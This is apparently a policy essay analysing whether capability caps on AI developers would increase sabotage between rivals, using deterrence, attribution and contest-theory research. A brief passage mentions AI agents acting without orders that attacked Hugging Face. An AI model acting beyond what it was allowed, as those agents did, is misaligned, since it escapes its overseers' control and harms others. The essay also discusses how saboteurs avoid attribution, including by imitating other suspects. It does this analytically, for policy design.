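In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to deliberately damage another organisation's computers. A serious first offence can bring up to ten years in prison, and victims can sue for their losses. Prison may deter managers more than a fine deters their company, because managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Damages deter less reliably because they depend on the victim's loss, which may be much less than the attacker's gain. They also do little to deter a company that would go bankrupt anyway if it lost the race.

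A state that sabotages a rival mainly has to fear retaliation. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) suggests that North Korea may be more aggressive online than the United States because it has no vulnerable technology sector to attack. By the same reasoning, the threat of retaliatory sabotage should restrain the United States and China more than a country with no AI industry, because both have one to lose.

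Retaliation can take a different form from the attack. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force. But a victim has to choose to retaliate, and it may fear the consequences too much to do so. F is therefore much less certain for states than for companies, even when everyone knows who carried out the sabotage.

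### Was it an attack, and whose?

Training runs fail for many innocent reasons. Chips break, data files contain errors, engineers choose bad settings, and ideas that worked on small models fail on large ones. A competent saboteur would try to make the damage look like one of these failures.

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes that a victim can make. The cases in the middle column are theirs.

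| Mistake | Past case | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection failure | Iran blamed Stuxnet's damage on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs | Alder writes off a sabotaged run as a bad idea |
| Misidentification | In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for an intrusion by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel | Alder blames Birch for an attack by Cedar |
| False alarm | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian attack, which was a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan | Alder accuses Birch after a chip fault |

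The second mistake nearly had serious consequences, because the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusion seemed to come from.

When detecting an attack and identifying the attacker are separate problems, the victim's confidence in its conclusion depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. Catching more attacks therefore doesn't make the victim more confident if false alarms rise in proportion. With a monitoring system that catches 80 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 8 per cent of quiet periods, Alder is exactly as sure of Birch's guilt as with one that catches 40 per cent and wrongly flags 4 per cent. The first system is still better because it catches twice as many attacks.

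Even after Alder finds an intruder in its systems, it has to rule out a disgruntled employee and an AI agent acting without orders, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Why one aggressor makes the others bolder

Baliga and colleagues model several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and it decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, such as which servers the attack came from or the style of the code, and chooses whether to retaliate and against whom. It wants to hit only the guilty party, and it retaliates when

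y > 1 − β

Here β is the probability, given the signal, that the suspect did it, and y is the benefit of hitting the right target, on a scale where the loss from hitting an innocent one is 1. If y is 0.3, the defender has to be more than 70 per cent sure.

An attacker goes ahead if its gain, x, is larger than the extra risk of retaliation that it brings on itself:

x > Σ (πᵢ − π₀)·rᵢ

The sum is over all possible signals. For each signal, πᵢ is its probability if this attacker strikes, π₀ is its probability if nobody does, and rᵢ is the probability that the defender retaliates against this attacker after seeing it. The variable x is measured in units of the harm that retaliation does.

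Suppose Alder suffers an attack and has two suspects, Birch and Cedar, who attack equally often. It finds a clue that is three times as likely if Birch did it than if Cedar did. Alder is then 75 per cent sure that Birch is guilty, which is enough to retaliate. If Cedar starts attacking twice as often, the same clue makes Alder only 60 per cent sure, so Birch escapes retaliation. Birch now has less to fear and attacks more often too, which takes some suspicion off Cedar.

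This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. If Birch and Cedar both double their attacks, Alder is again 75 per cent sure. It may even be surer that an attack took place, since false alarms now make up a smaller share of the apparent attacks it sees. A cap would therefore weaken deterrence in this way if it made one developer much more hostile, because that developer would be blamed for some of the others' attacks, but not if it tempted every developer equally.

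Alexander Wolitzky, one of the model's creators, told MIT News that if America's first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity. Similarly, if American investigators assumed that every attack on an American AI company came from China, American companies could attack each other more safely.

Some attackers imitate a more likely suspect. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the best parties to imitate are those that attack often and are easy to detect and identify. A developer whose agents have already broken into other companies' systems would be a good one to imitate.

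The model does not account for attackers in a race benefiting from each other's attacks. If Birch is likely to sabotage Alder anyway, Cedar may leave it to Birch and take no risk itself. One aggressor would then embolden the others less than the model predicts.

### When better attribution backfires

Governments tend to assume that better attribution always deters attacks. Baliga and colleagues find that this depends on what improves:

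| Change | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks and always identifying who did them | Never more |
| Missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong party | Never more |
| Fewer false alarms | Never more |
| Detecting more attacks, with identification as good as before | Never more |
| Detecting more attacks that are hard to pin on anyone | Can be more |
| Refining evidence that was already enough to trigger retaliation | Can be more |

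They illustrate the fifth row with an invented case in which Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look unmistakably Saudi. Iran retaliates against whichever country an attack appears to come from. Israel attacks at four in five opportunities and Saudi Arabia at one in two.

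Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which starts attacking at every opportunity. That makes Iran less sure about the attacks that look Israeli, because more of them are really Saudi. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

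The last row is perhaps more surprising, because it shows that better detection can lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States retaliates fairly often when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers code that only North Korea uses and that appears in some of its attacks. When the code is missing, the United States is now more inclined to suspect a false alarm. In Baliga and colleagues' example, North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

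The fifth row is the more worrying one for AI developers, because a company could install tools that reveal tampering with its training runs but not who did it. However, the model includes only one benefit of detection, the chance to retaliate. A developer that discovers tampering can also return to a clean copy of its AI model, which reduces what the saboteur gains. This result therefore seems a poor reason to avoid better detection.

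In the model, giving a defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, whereas giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because a defender that isn't sure will use the milder one instead. A defender also deters more attacks if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate. In one example, a defender that can't commit retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is weak or strong. If it can commit, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, and attacks fall.

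*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) adds that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by hinting at its ability to retaliate, even if the attacker can't check the claim.

### Victims who say nothing

Some victims do nothing even when they know who attacked them. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models when it is rational to tolerate an attack and when to blame someone publicly. Robert Axelrod, a co-author, told R&D World that publicly blaming the attacker and retaliating isn't always right, because the attacker may not be vulnerable.

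A sabotaged AI developer has further reasons to keep quiet, as ByteDance did at first about its intern. If it accuses a rival, customers and investors learn that its security failed, and other rivals learn that an attack can work. The q in the penalty condition should therefore be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and then acts on that knowledge, which may be much lower than the chance of identification alone.

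### Equal capabilities mean more suspects

A cap can also make attribution harder by increasing the number of rivals capable of an attack. Suppose Alder establishes that an attack required agents running on a model that scores at least 80. Before the cap, Birch is the only rival with such a model, so it is the only suspect. The cap then holds the leaders at 80 until three other developers catch up, which leaves Alder with four suspects.

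If all four rivals were equally likely to attack, each starts with a 25 per cent chance of being guilty. Alder again finds a clue that is three times as likely if Birch did it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Birch is guilty is 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50 per cent. In general, with m suspects and a clue that is L times as likely if Birch did it, the chance is

L / (L + m − 1)

| Capable rivals | Chance that Birch is guilty, if L = 3 | L needed for 95% certainty |
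|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | No clue needed |
| 2 | 75% | 19 |
| 4 | 50% | 57 |
| 6 | 38% | 95 |

American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so with four suspects Alder would narrowly fail to prove its case. A criminal court would require far stronger evidence. The expected penalty for sabotage could therefore fall sharply even though Alder's investigators were as good as before.

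More rivals at the same level also reduce the gain from sabotage. With four such rivals, Birch gets only a quarter of what Alder loses. It's hard to say which effect is larger. If the clues are strong enough to convict even with four suspects, the smaller gain should matter more. If they are just strong enough with two, adding two more could remove the penalty entirely.

All this assumes that only a highly capable developer could have carried out the attack. If a bribed employee or a few hired hackers could have done it, there were already many suspects before the cap. American developers are also already similar in capability, so for them a cap would mostly add suspects among developers that are currently less capable.

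### What happens when everyone knows the saboteur?

*Sabotage in Corporate Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2007) studies sabotage between employees competing for a prize. An earlier version, *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004), describes an experiment with 180 students at the University of Bonn. They played in groups of three that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, students first chose whether to make effort more expensive for each of their two rivals. They then paid for effort, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner, with each student's chance equal to their share of the group's effort.

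Some students were "favourites", who paid less for effort, and others were "underdogs". In half the groups, students could see how much sabotage they had suffered, but could tell who was responsible only if both rivals had done it. In the other half, they always learned who had sabotaged them. The table shows how often students sabotaged a rival when they had the chance.

| Group | Saboteur hidden | Saboteur revealed |
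|---|---|---|
| Three equals | 48% | 54% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | 55% | 40% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | 63% | 53% |

Revealing the saboteur reduced sabotage in the unequal groups but not in the equal ones. When saboteurs were hidden, the equal groups sabotaged less than any of the unequal groups, the opposite of what the contest model with a bell curve would suggest. The equal groups sabotaged most when saboteurs were known, though only slightly more than the groups with two underdogs.

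This experiment doesn't test the contest model directly, because its own theory predicts that everyone will sabotage at every opportunity, whatever the mix of abilities. There were only ten groups of each kind, so the small rise among equals may be chance. Still, the results suggest that better attribution might do less to restrain developers after a cap has made them equal.

Identified saboteurs risked retaliation but not a fine. Students who knew who had sabotaged them were more likely to sabotage that person in the next round, while those who didn't know often sabotaged both rivals. In groups with one favourite, for instance, underdogs who had been sabotaged once responded by sabotaging both rivals 58 per cent of the time when the culprit was hidden and 33 per cent when the culprit was known. Poor attribution can therefore lead victims to retaliate against people who had not sabotaged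 them.

Repeated contact may also reduce sabotage. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that people chose sabotage less often when they kept the same opponent than when they changed opponents, although sabotage didn't fall on every measure. Competition among a small set of leading AI developers is more like keeping the same opponent.

### What happens when a penalty disappears?

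A rule change in judo provides evidence on how the size of a penalty affects sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012), the source of the earlier data on penalised defensive moves, compared the world championships of 2007 and 2009. In 2007 a fighter's first minor penalty gave the opponent the lowest score in the sport. The governing body abolished that score at the beginning of 2009, so the first penalty became a warning that didn't affect the score, though further penalties still did.

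Fighters responded strongly. The share who received no penalty fell from 66.3 to 42.3 per cent, and the average number of penalties per fighter more than doubled, from 0.46 to 0.99. Some of the increase could be because referees gave a first penalty more readily once it did no harm, much as racing stewards may have watched handicaps more closely. But the change was so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

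The lowest score was a small punishment, but removing it had a big effect on sabotage. However, in judo three referees watch two people on a mat, so q is close to 1. The study is good evidence that sabotage responds to penalties when identification is nearly certain, but an AI developer that expected to stay anonymous might ignore a much larger penalty.

### Catching a developer that breaks the cap

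A regulator that is good at counting chips may be no help in finding a saboteur, because a developer can sabotage a rival without breaking a cap, or break a cap without sabotaging anyone, and the two require different evidence. Proving that Birch attacked Alder requires evidence from Alder's systems, while proving that Birch broke a cap requires evidence from Birch's own data centres, such as how many chips they hold and what those chips have been doing.

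If Birch can't check whether Alder is obeying the cap, it may attack out of fear that Alder is secretly pulling ahead. It could then describe the attack as enforcement, as a state would under MAIM. Good verification would remove some of that fear and most of the excuse.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models whether two states could restrain themselves in this way. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

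Domestic oversight is essential because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying. Restraint can fail even when both states want it, if one doubts the other will make its industry transparent. RAND therefore regards licences, audits, incident reports and registers of computing power as part of national security. The same records might occasionally help trace an attack, for example by showing who was running thousands of agents that day.

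Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, since the cheater would suffer too. It does much less to deter a state from cheating to reach AGI first, so a rival has to be able to detect that kind of cheating.

Even reliable detection deters cheating less as AGI approaches, because there is less time left to punish it. Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating, and its rival has an even chance of detecting this immediately and then imposing a penalty of 10 a year until AGI arrives. The expected penalty is 50 if AGI is ten years away, which outweighs the gain, but only 15 if AGI is three years away. RAND recommends preparing penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives, and doing so early. One possibility might be to share the benefits of AGI only with states that had kept to the agreement.

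Penalties for sabotage have the same weakness, because lawsuits can take years and a company that expected to win the race within one year might not care about a verdict in three. This suggests that the law would deter sabotage least when winning was worth the most and seemed closest.

### Inspections can show a rival what to strike

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control, because inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the notice for a seminar by Vaynman, explains that information from monitoring can reveal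 a state's other capabilities or its targets.

AI may be an especially difficult case because its technology has so many civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. The chips that train a dangerous model can also serve ordinary customers, so inspectors can't always just count chips and may need to know what they are running. That information would also help a saboteur. A list of data centres helps to plan a missile strike, a network diagram helps to plan a cyberattack, and a training schedule shows when either attack would do the most damage.

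This harm could outweigh the direct effect of the cap. Suppose Alder and Birch learned enough about each other from inspections to make each unit of sabotage 20 per cent more damaging, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6. At a gap of 0, each company's sabotage would rise from 0.199 to 0.239, and the damage from it would rise by 0.044 units, from 0.100 to 0.144. Closing the gap from 1 to 0 adds slightly less damage, 0.039 units.

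Companies under one government are less exposed, because they can let a regulator inspect them instead of inspecting each other. But the regulator's files would be worth stealing, and a rival might try to recruit one of the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each company.

RAND suggests technology that proves compliance without revealing sensitive information. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. Trusted hardware can sign a record of its work. A developer could then show that it had stayed below a training ceiling without revealing its methods or network layout. The signed records could also help it work out when someone had tampered with a run.

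These methods can't hide a large data centre, but satellites can usually find one anyway. They protect the information that an ordinary inspection would newly expose, so they might reduce the problem a good deal if they worked. A flaw in the hardware could be worse than no inspections, because an attacker who found it might be able to fake compliance or get into every site using the same chips.

Both rivals would also have to trust the system. RAND points out that mutual restraint depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, and suggests that the other state consider paying for some of its rival's oversight or sharing a monitoring platform with it.

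## Which features of a cap would reduce sabotage?

Penalties and inspections raise the expected punishment for sabotage. A rule-maker can also design a cap so that developers gain less from sabotage. In the earlier contest model, the last unit of sabotage is worth α·g(Δ)·v, and narrowing the gap raises g(Δ). To offset that, the rule-maker can shrink the prize v, help developers defend themselves so that α falls, or narrow the gap by less.

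### A smaller prize

Lazear proposed reducing sabotage at work by shrinking the prize. If luck follows a bell curve, closing a gap of Δ leaves sabotage unchanged if the prize falls to e^(−Δ²/2) of its old value. The required cut is 12 per cent for a gap of 0.5, 39 per cent for a gap of 1 and 86 per cent for a gap of 2. This remedy is therefore more practical for companies that are already close.

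Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Laboratory Experiment*, tested Lazear's idea on students in groups of four. One student played the employer and chose how to pay the other three, who then chose how much to work and how much to sabotage both colleagues. A 2009 version of the paper gives these averages for the main experiment:

| | Equal pay | Extra pay for the winner |
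|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output after sabotage | 13.6 | 16.0 |

Equal pay came with about half as much sabotage, but also a third less effort. An employer would regret the lost effort, but a regulator who wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome it, unless developers also cut their safety work.

A modest cut in the prize may reduce sabotage less than the formula implies. Compared with equal pay, the smallest bonus for winning added 4.4 units of sabotage, and a bonus four times as large added only 8.2. Students also committed some sabotage when there was nothing to win.

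Football provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In 1995 Spain's league raised the reward for a win from two points to three to encourage attacking play. A draw was still worth one point, so the advantage of winning over drawing doubled. *Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) compared league matches with the same teams' matches in a competition whose rewards hadn't changed. Teams attacked more, but they also sabotaged their opponents substantially more, and they scored no more goals overall.

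In *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010) counted red cards, which referees give for the worst fouls or for repeated ones. The table shows red cards per match in the seasons before and after the change.

| Offender's team was | 1994–95 | 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Ahead | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

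Red cards increased most for teams that were ahead, from roughly 27 to 60, though the later season had more matches. The numbers are small, and comparing one season before the change with one after can't rule out other causes. Still, they suggest that teams foul more to protect a lead when they have more to lose. A smaller prize might therefore reduce sabotage by Alder, the leader, more than sabotage by Birch.

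### Would sharing the benefits of AI shrink the prize?

A levy on profits can reduce the incentive for sabotage by shrinking the prize for winning, which is the difference between what the winner and the loser end up with. Suppose Alder and Birch each pay 40 per cent of their profits into a fund and split it equally. The winner ends up with $880 million instead of $1,000 million, and the loser with $520 million instead of $400 million. The prize falls from $600 million to $360 million, which is just enough to offset the effect of closing a gap of 1. A 40 per cent tax on profits that was spent on the public would shrink the prize by the same amount, but an equal grant to both companies would leave it unchanged.

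A government can tax companies, but nobody can force a winning state to share. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) explains why cash wouldn't keep a lagging state out of the race. If the leader pays in advance, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the laggard knows this from the start.

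They suggest sharing knowledge instead, much as countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. In their model, two states make discoveries at random until one reaches "transformative AI", and research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes. The gap between them stays constant, so the laggard could always start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

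When ordinary AI advances are so valuable that even a distant laggard would keep racing, the pact may work only if the leader has a moderate lead. In one example, that lead must be exactly two discoveries. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries.

Stafford and Trager don't model sabotage, but their example gives a reason to be careful with levelling: a cap that narrowed the gap between leader and laggard from two discoveries to one would destroy the pact. Shrinking the prize could also backfire here, because when the stakes are high, the leader has more to lose if the laggard overtakes it and can be more willing to share.

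### When a ceiling removes the reward for going further

A ceiling on capability could shrink the prize without any sharing. Suppose the ceiling closes a gap of 1 between the companies and rules out products that account for $400 million of the $600 million prize. Each company's sabotage then falls from 0.121 to 0.066. If the banned products account for only $100 million, sabotage rises from 0.121 to 0.166.

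A cap has to look permanent, or at least long-lasting, to reduce sabotage. If two rival developers, Alder and Birch, expect it to end in two years, the reward for leading when it ends is only slightly delayed. Even under a permanent cap, a developer could gain by pushing its rival below the cap, since a fault in Alder's model could send most of its customers to Birch.

### Fixed standards instead of rankings

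Del Corral and colleagues point out that Lazear's prediction applies when rewards depend only on relative performance. Suppose a regulator gives its one permit for the next large training run to the developer with the better safety record. Birch can then win the permit by damaging Alder's record. If every developer that passes a fixed test gets a permit, Birch gains nothing from the regulator when Alder fails.

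Unlike equal pay, a fixed standard also rewards honest work, since Birch still has to pass. This is a good reason to prefer the capability thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI favour to anything like Formula One's sliding scale. A sliding scale makes first place less attractive, but it also gives developers a reason to hide their progress and exaggerate their rivals'.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose thresholds for when AI that automates AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safer automation or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also say that rules should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. A ranking that slows the leading developer would do this if that developer was also the most cautious.

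Fixed standards can't stop customers from comparing models, so part of the prize will still depend on rank. They are also hard to set, because a standard that is too lax changes nothing, and one that only a single company can meet makes the permit a prize again. Birch could still delay Alder by tampering with Alder's model before a test, but a prompt retest after a proven attack would reduce what Birch gains.

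### How far should a cap narrow the gap?

A rule-maker could leave part of the leader's advantage in place. In the worked example, slightly reducing the gap, Δ, adds sabotage in proportion to Δ·g(Δ), which is largest when Δ is 1. The next table shows how much sabotage each half-unit reduction adds.

| Change in gap | Sabotage added by each company |
|---|---|
| 3 to 2.5 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 to 2 | 0.018 |
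| 2 to 1.5 | 0.038 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.056 |
| 1 to 0.5 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 to 0 | 0.023 |

Suppose a rule-maker narrows a gap of 3 between companies in half-unit steps, and the benefit of each step equals the harm from 0.03 units of sabotage by each company. The rule-maker should stop at a gap of 2, because the next three steps would do more harm than good. If the benefit of each step instead equals the harm from 0.05 units, the rule-maker should close the gap completely. The middle steps would still do slightly more harm than good, but the earlier and later steps would more than offset this.

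If companies start only 1 unit apart and each step is worth 0.04, halving the gap does more harm than good, but closing it completely has a very small net benefit. Partly closing a gap can therefore be worse than either leaving it alone or closing it completely. The earlier calculation for disabling attacks also counts against stopping halfway, since cutting the gap from 2 to 1 left Birch's motive to attack as strong as before and strengthened Alder's.

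No regulator could measure a gap this precisely. Still, partial levelling adds little sabotage when one developer is far ahead, and it's a poor compromise when rivals are already fairly close.

### Does levelling make AI safer?

The calculation assumes that levelling does some good. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show that it might not. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which helps prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone. Nobody can sabotage anyone. A developer's odds of avoiding disaster are

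A × (safety compute)^a ÷ (performance)^θ

where performance is B × (performance compute)^b. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, while a and b measure how quickly each improves with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

A rule that halved both kinds of compute would multiply the odds of safety by 0.5^(a − θb). If a and b are both 0.5 and θ is 2, halving the compute of a developer with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster raises that chance to 85 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 77 per cent, because the developer loses more from doing less safety work than it gains from having a weaker system. Safety improves only if θ is greater than a/b, and Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when they raise the price of compute for two identical developers.

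The paper also examines subsidies that help one developer more than another. When θ is high, which it considers probably more likely, bringing rivals closer together leads them to cut corners on safety. It is then better to help the stronger developer, or in some cases nobody. When θ is low, helping the weaker one can be better. A very large subsidy to a single developer makes disaster unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the winner can therefore be careful.

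That last result would be hard to use between states. A huge lead for one developer removes the motive for small acts of sabotage, but it could persuade a rival state to attack before the lead becomes permanent. The results are patterns in the model, found by numerical calculations at many test points, and have not been proved.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at the number of competitors instead of the gap between them. Firms in their model also divide resources between speed and safety, but the model does not cover sabotage. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so restricting compute may do harm. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so a restriction helps.

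Above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. She favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

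Limiting the number of competitors would probably increase sabotage. In the earlier example, each of six equal companies did 0.03 units of sabotage, while each of two did 0.199. A government that merged six developers into two might make them more careful but also give them much stronger reasons to attack each other.

A publicly supported project that puts safety first, which the Chicago researchers also consider, might avoid some of this. They expect such a project to make private competitors more cautious. If it were also well defended, Alder and Birch would gain less by attacking each other, because each would still have to beat the public project.

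### Exempting security from the cap

A cap on a developer's total compute or spending would make security and training compete for the same limited budget. Scanning code for tampering, checking training data and running AI agents that look for intruders all use compute. When compute is scarce, a company may be tempted to cut these first, because doing so won't lower its model's score.

Weaker security raises both the amount of sabotage and the damage, α, that each unit does. Each company's sabotage is α·g(Δ)·v, so the total damage is α²·g(Δ)·v, and doubling α quadruples it. Better security is an efficient remedy for the same reason. To keep the damage constant when a cap closes a gap of 1, security has to lower α by only 22 per cent, whereas the prize would have to be cut by 39 per cent.

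Exempting security staff from a cap would also give engineers an alternative to sabotage when the cap limits training. If a company can still hire as many people as it likes for security, some of its engineers' time will go into defence.

If a cap exempted all security work, developers could disguise training as security, because both use the same chips. An AI model trained to find weaknesses in its developer's own systems could also find them in a rival's. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about companies labelling capability research as safety work. It would be safer to exempt staff, buildings and audited security tools completely, and to give each company a fixed extra allowance of compute for defence.

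An exemption permits spending but does not require it. A company that expects its rivals to be the main targets may still spend too little on security. A minimum security standard for every frontier developer would address this and stop attackers from moving on to the weakest company.

### How should the rule end?

The end of a cap may be as dangerous as its beginning. In the Cologne experiment, sabotage rose after a levelling rule ended, although possibly only to its usual level. With AI, the period just before the cap ends could matter even more. Suppose Alder has kept its spare chips in storage and will go from level with Birch to 4 units ahead when the cap ends. In the earlier calculation, a disabling attack raises Birch's chance of winning by 50 percentage points before the jump and by only 16 afterwards, so Birch's best time to attack would be the last weeks of the cap.

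Raising the ceiling in small steps would make the change less abrupt. The rule-maker could also let each developer continue when it passes a safety test, so that developers have no single date to prepare for. Both approaches have drawbacks, since a rule with no clear end may become permanent through inertia, and companies can lobby for years over each step.

A fixed end date could also weaken cooperation. In a variant of Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, the employer and the three workers could send messages to the whole group, and average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4, partly because employers chose equal pay about twice as often. But the benefit disappeared in the last round, when the group had no more rounds to play together. Developers that behave well because they will meet again next year may likewise turn to sabotage near the end of the arrangement if they know when it ends.

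### Is equalising worth some extra sabotage?

The extra damage from sabotage might be small enough to accept. In the worked example, closing a gap of 1 lowers each company's output by another 0.039 units, or less than one point on a test where they score between 60 and 100. People who want AI to advance more slowly might also not mind the lost progress.

A cap might still be worthwhile even if it led to more serious attacks. Suppose it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of a disabling attack from 2 to 3.1 per cent, the increase implied by the horse-racing data. The cap does more good than harm unless the attack would be at least nine-tenths as bad as the catastrophe. Losing a data centre would be much less bad than that, but an attack that led to war between nuclear powers might be bad enough.

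The argument against equalising is that it may bring no benefit to offset the sabotage. If the case Jensen and colleagues consider more likely holds, close rivals neglect safety, and a rule that narrows the gap between them would increase both neglect and sabotage. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the drawbacks. They want the United States to extend its lead over China to give it more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations.

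Given the risk of sabotage, a cap seems easier to justify among American companies than between the United States and China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is likewise more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though not very hopeful about either. A cap between the two countries would close a larger gap than one among American companies, and there would be no court to turn to, so it would need a much bigger safety benefit to justify the risk.
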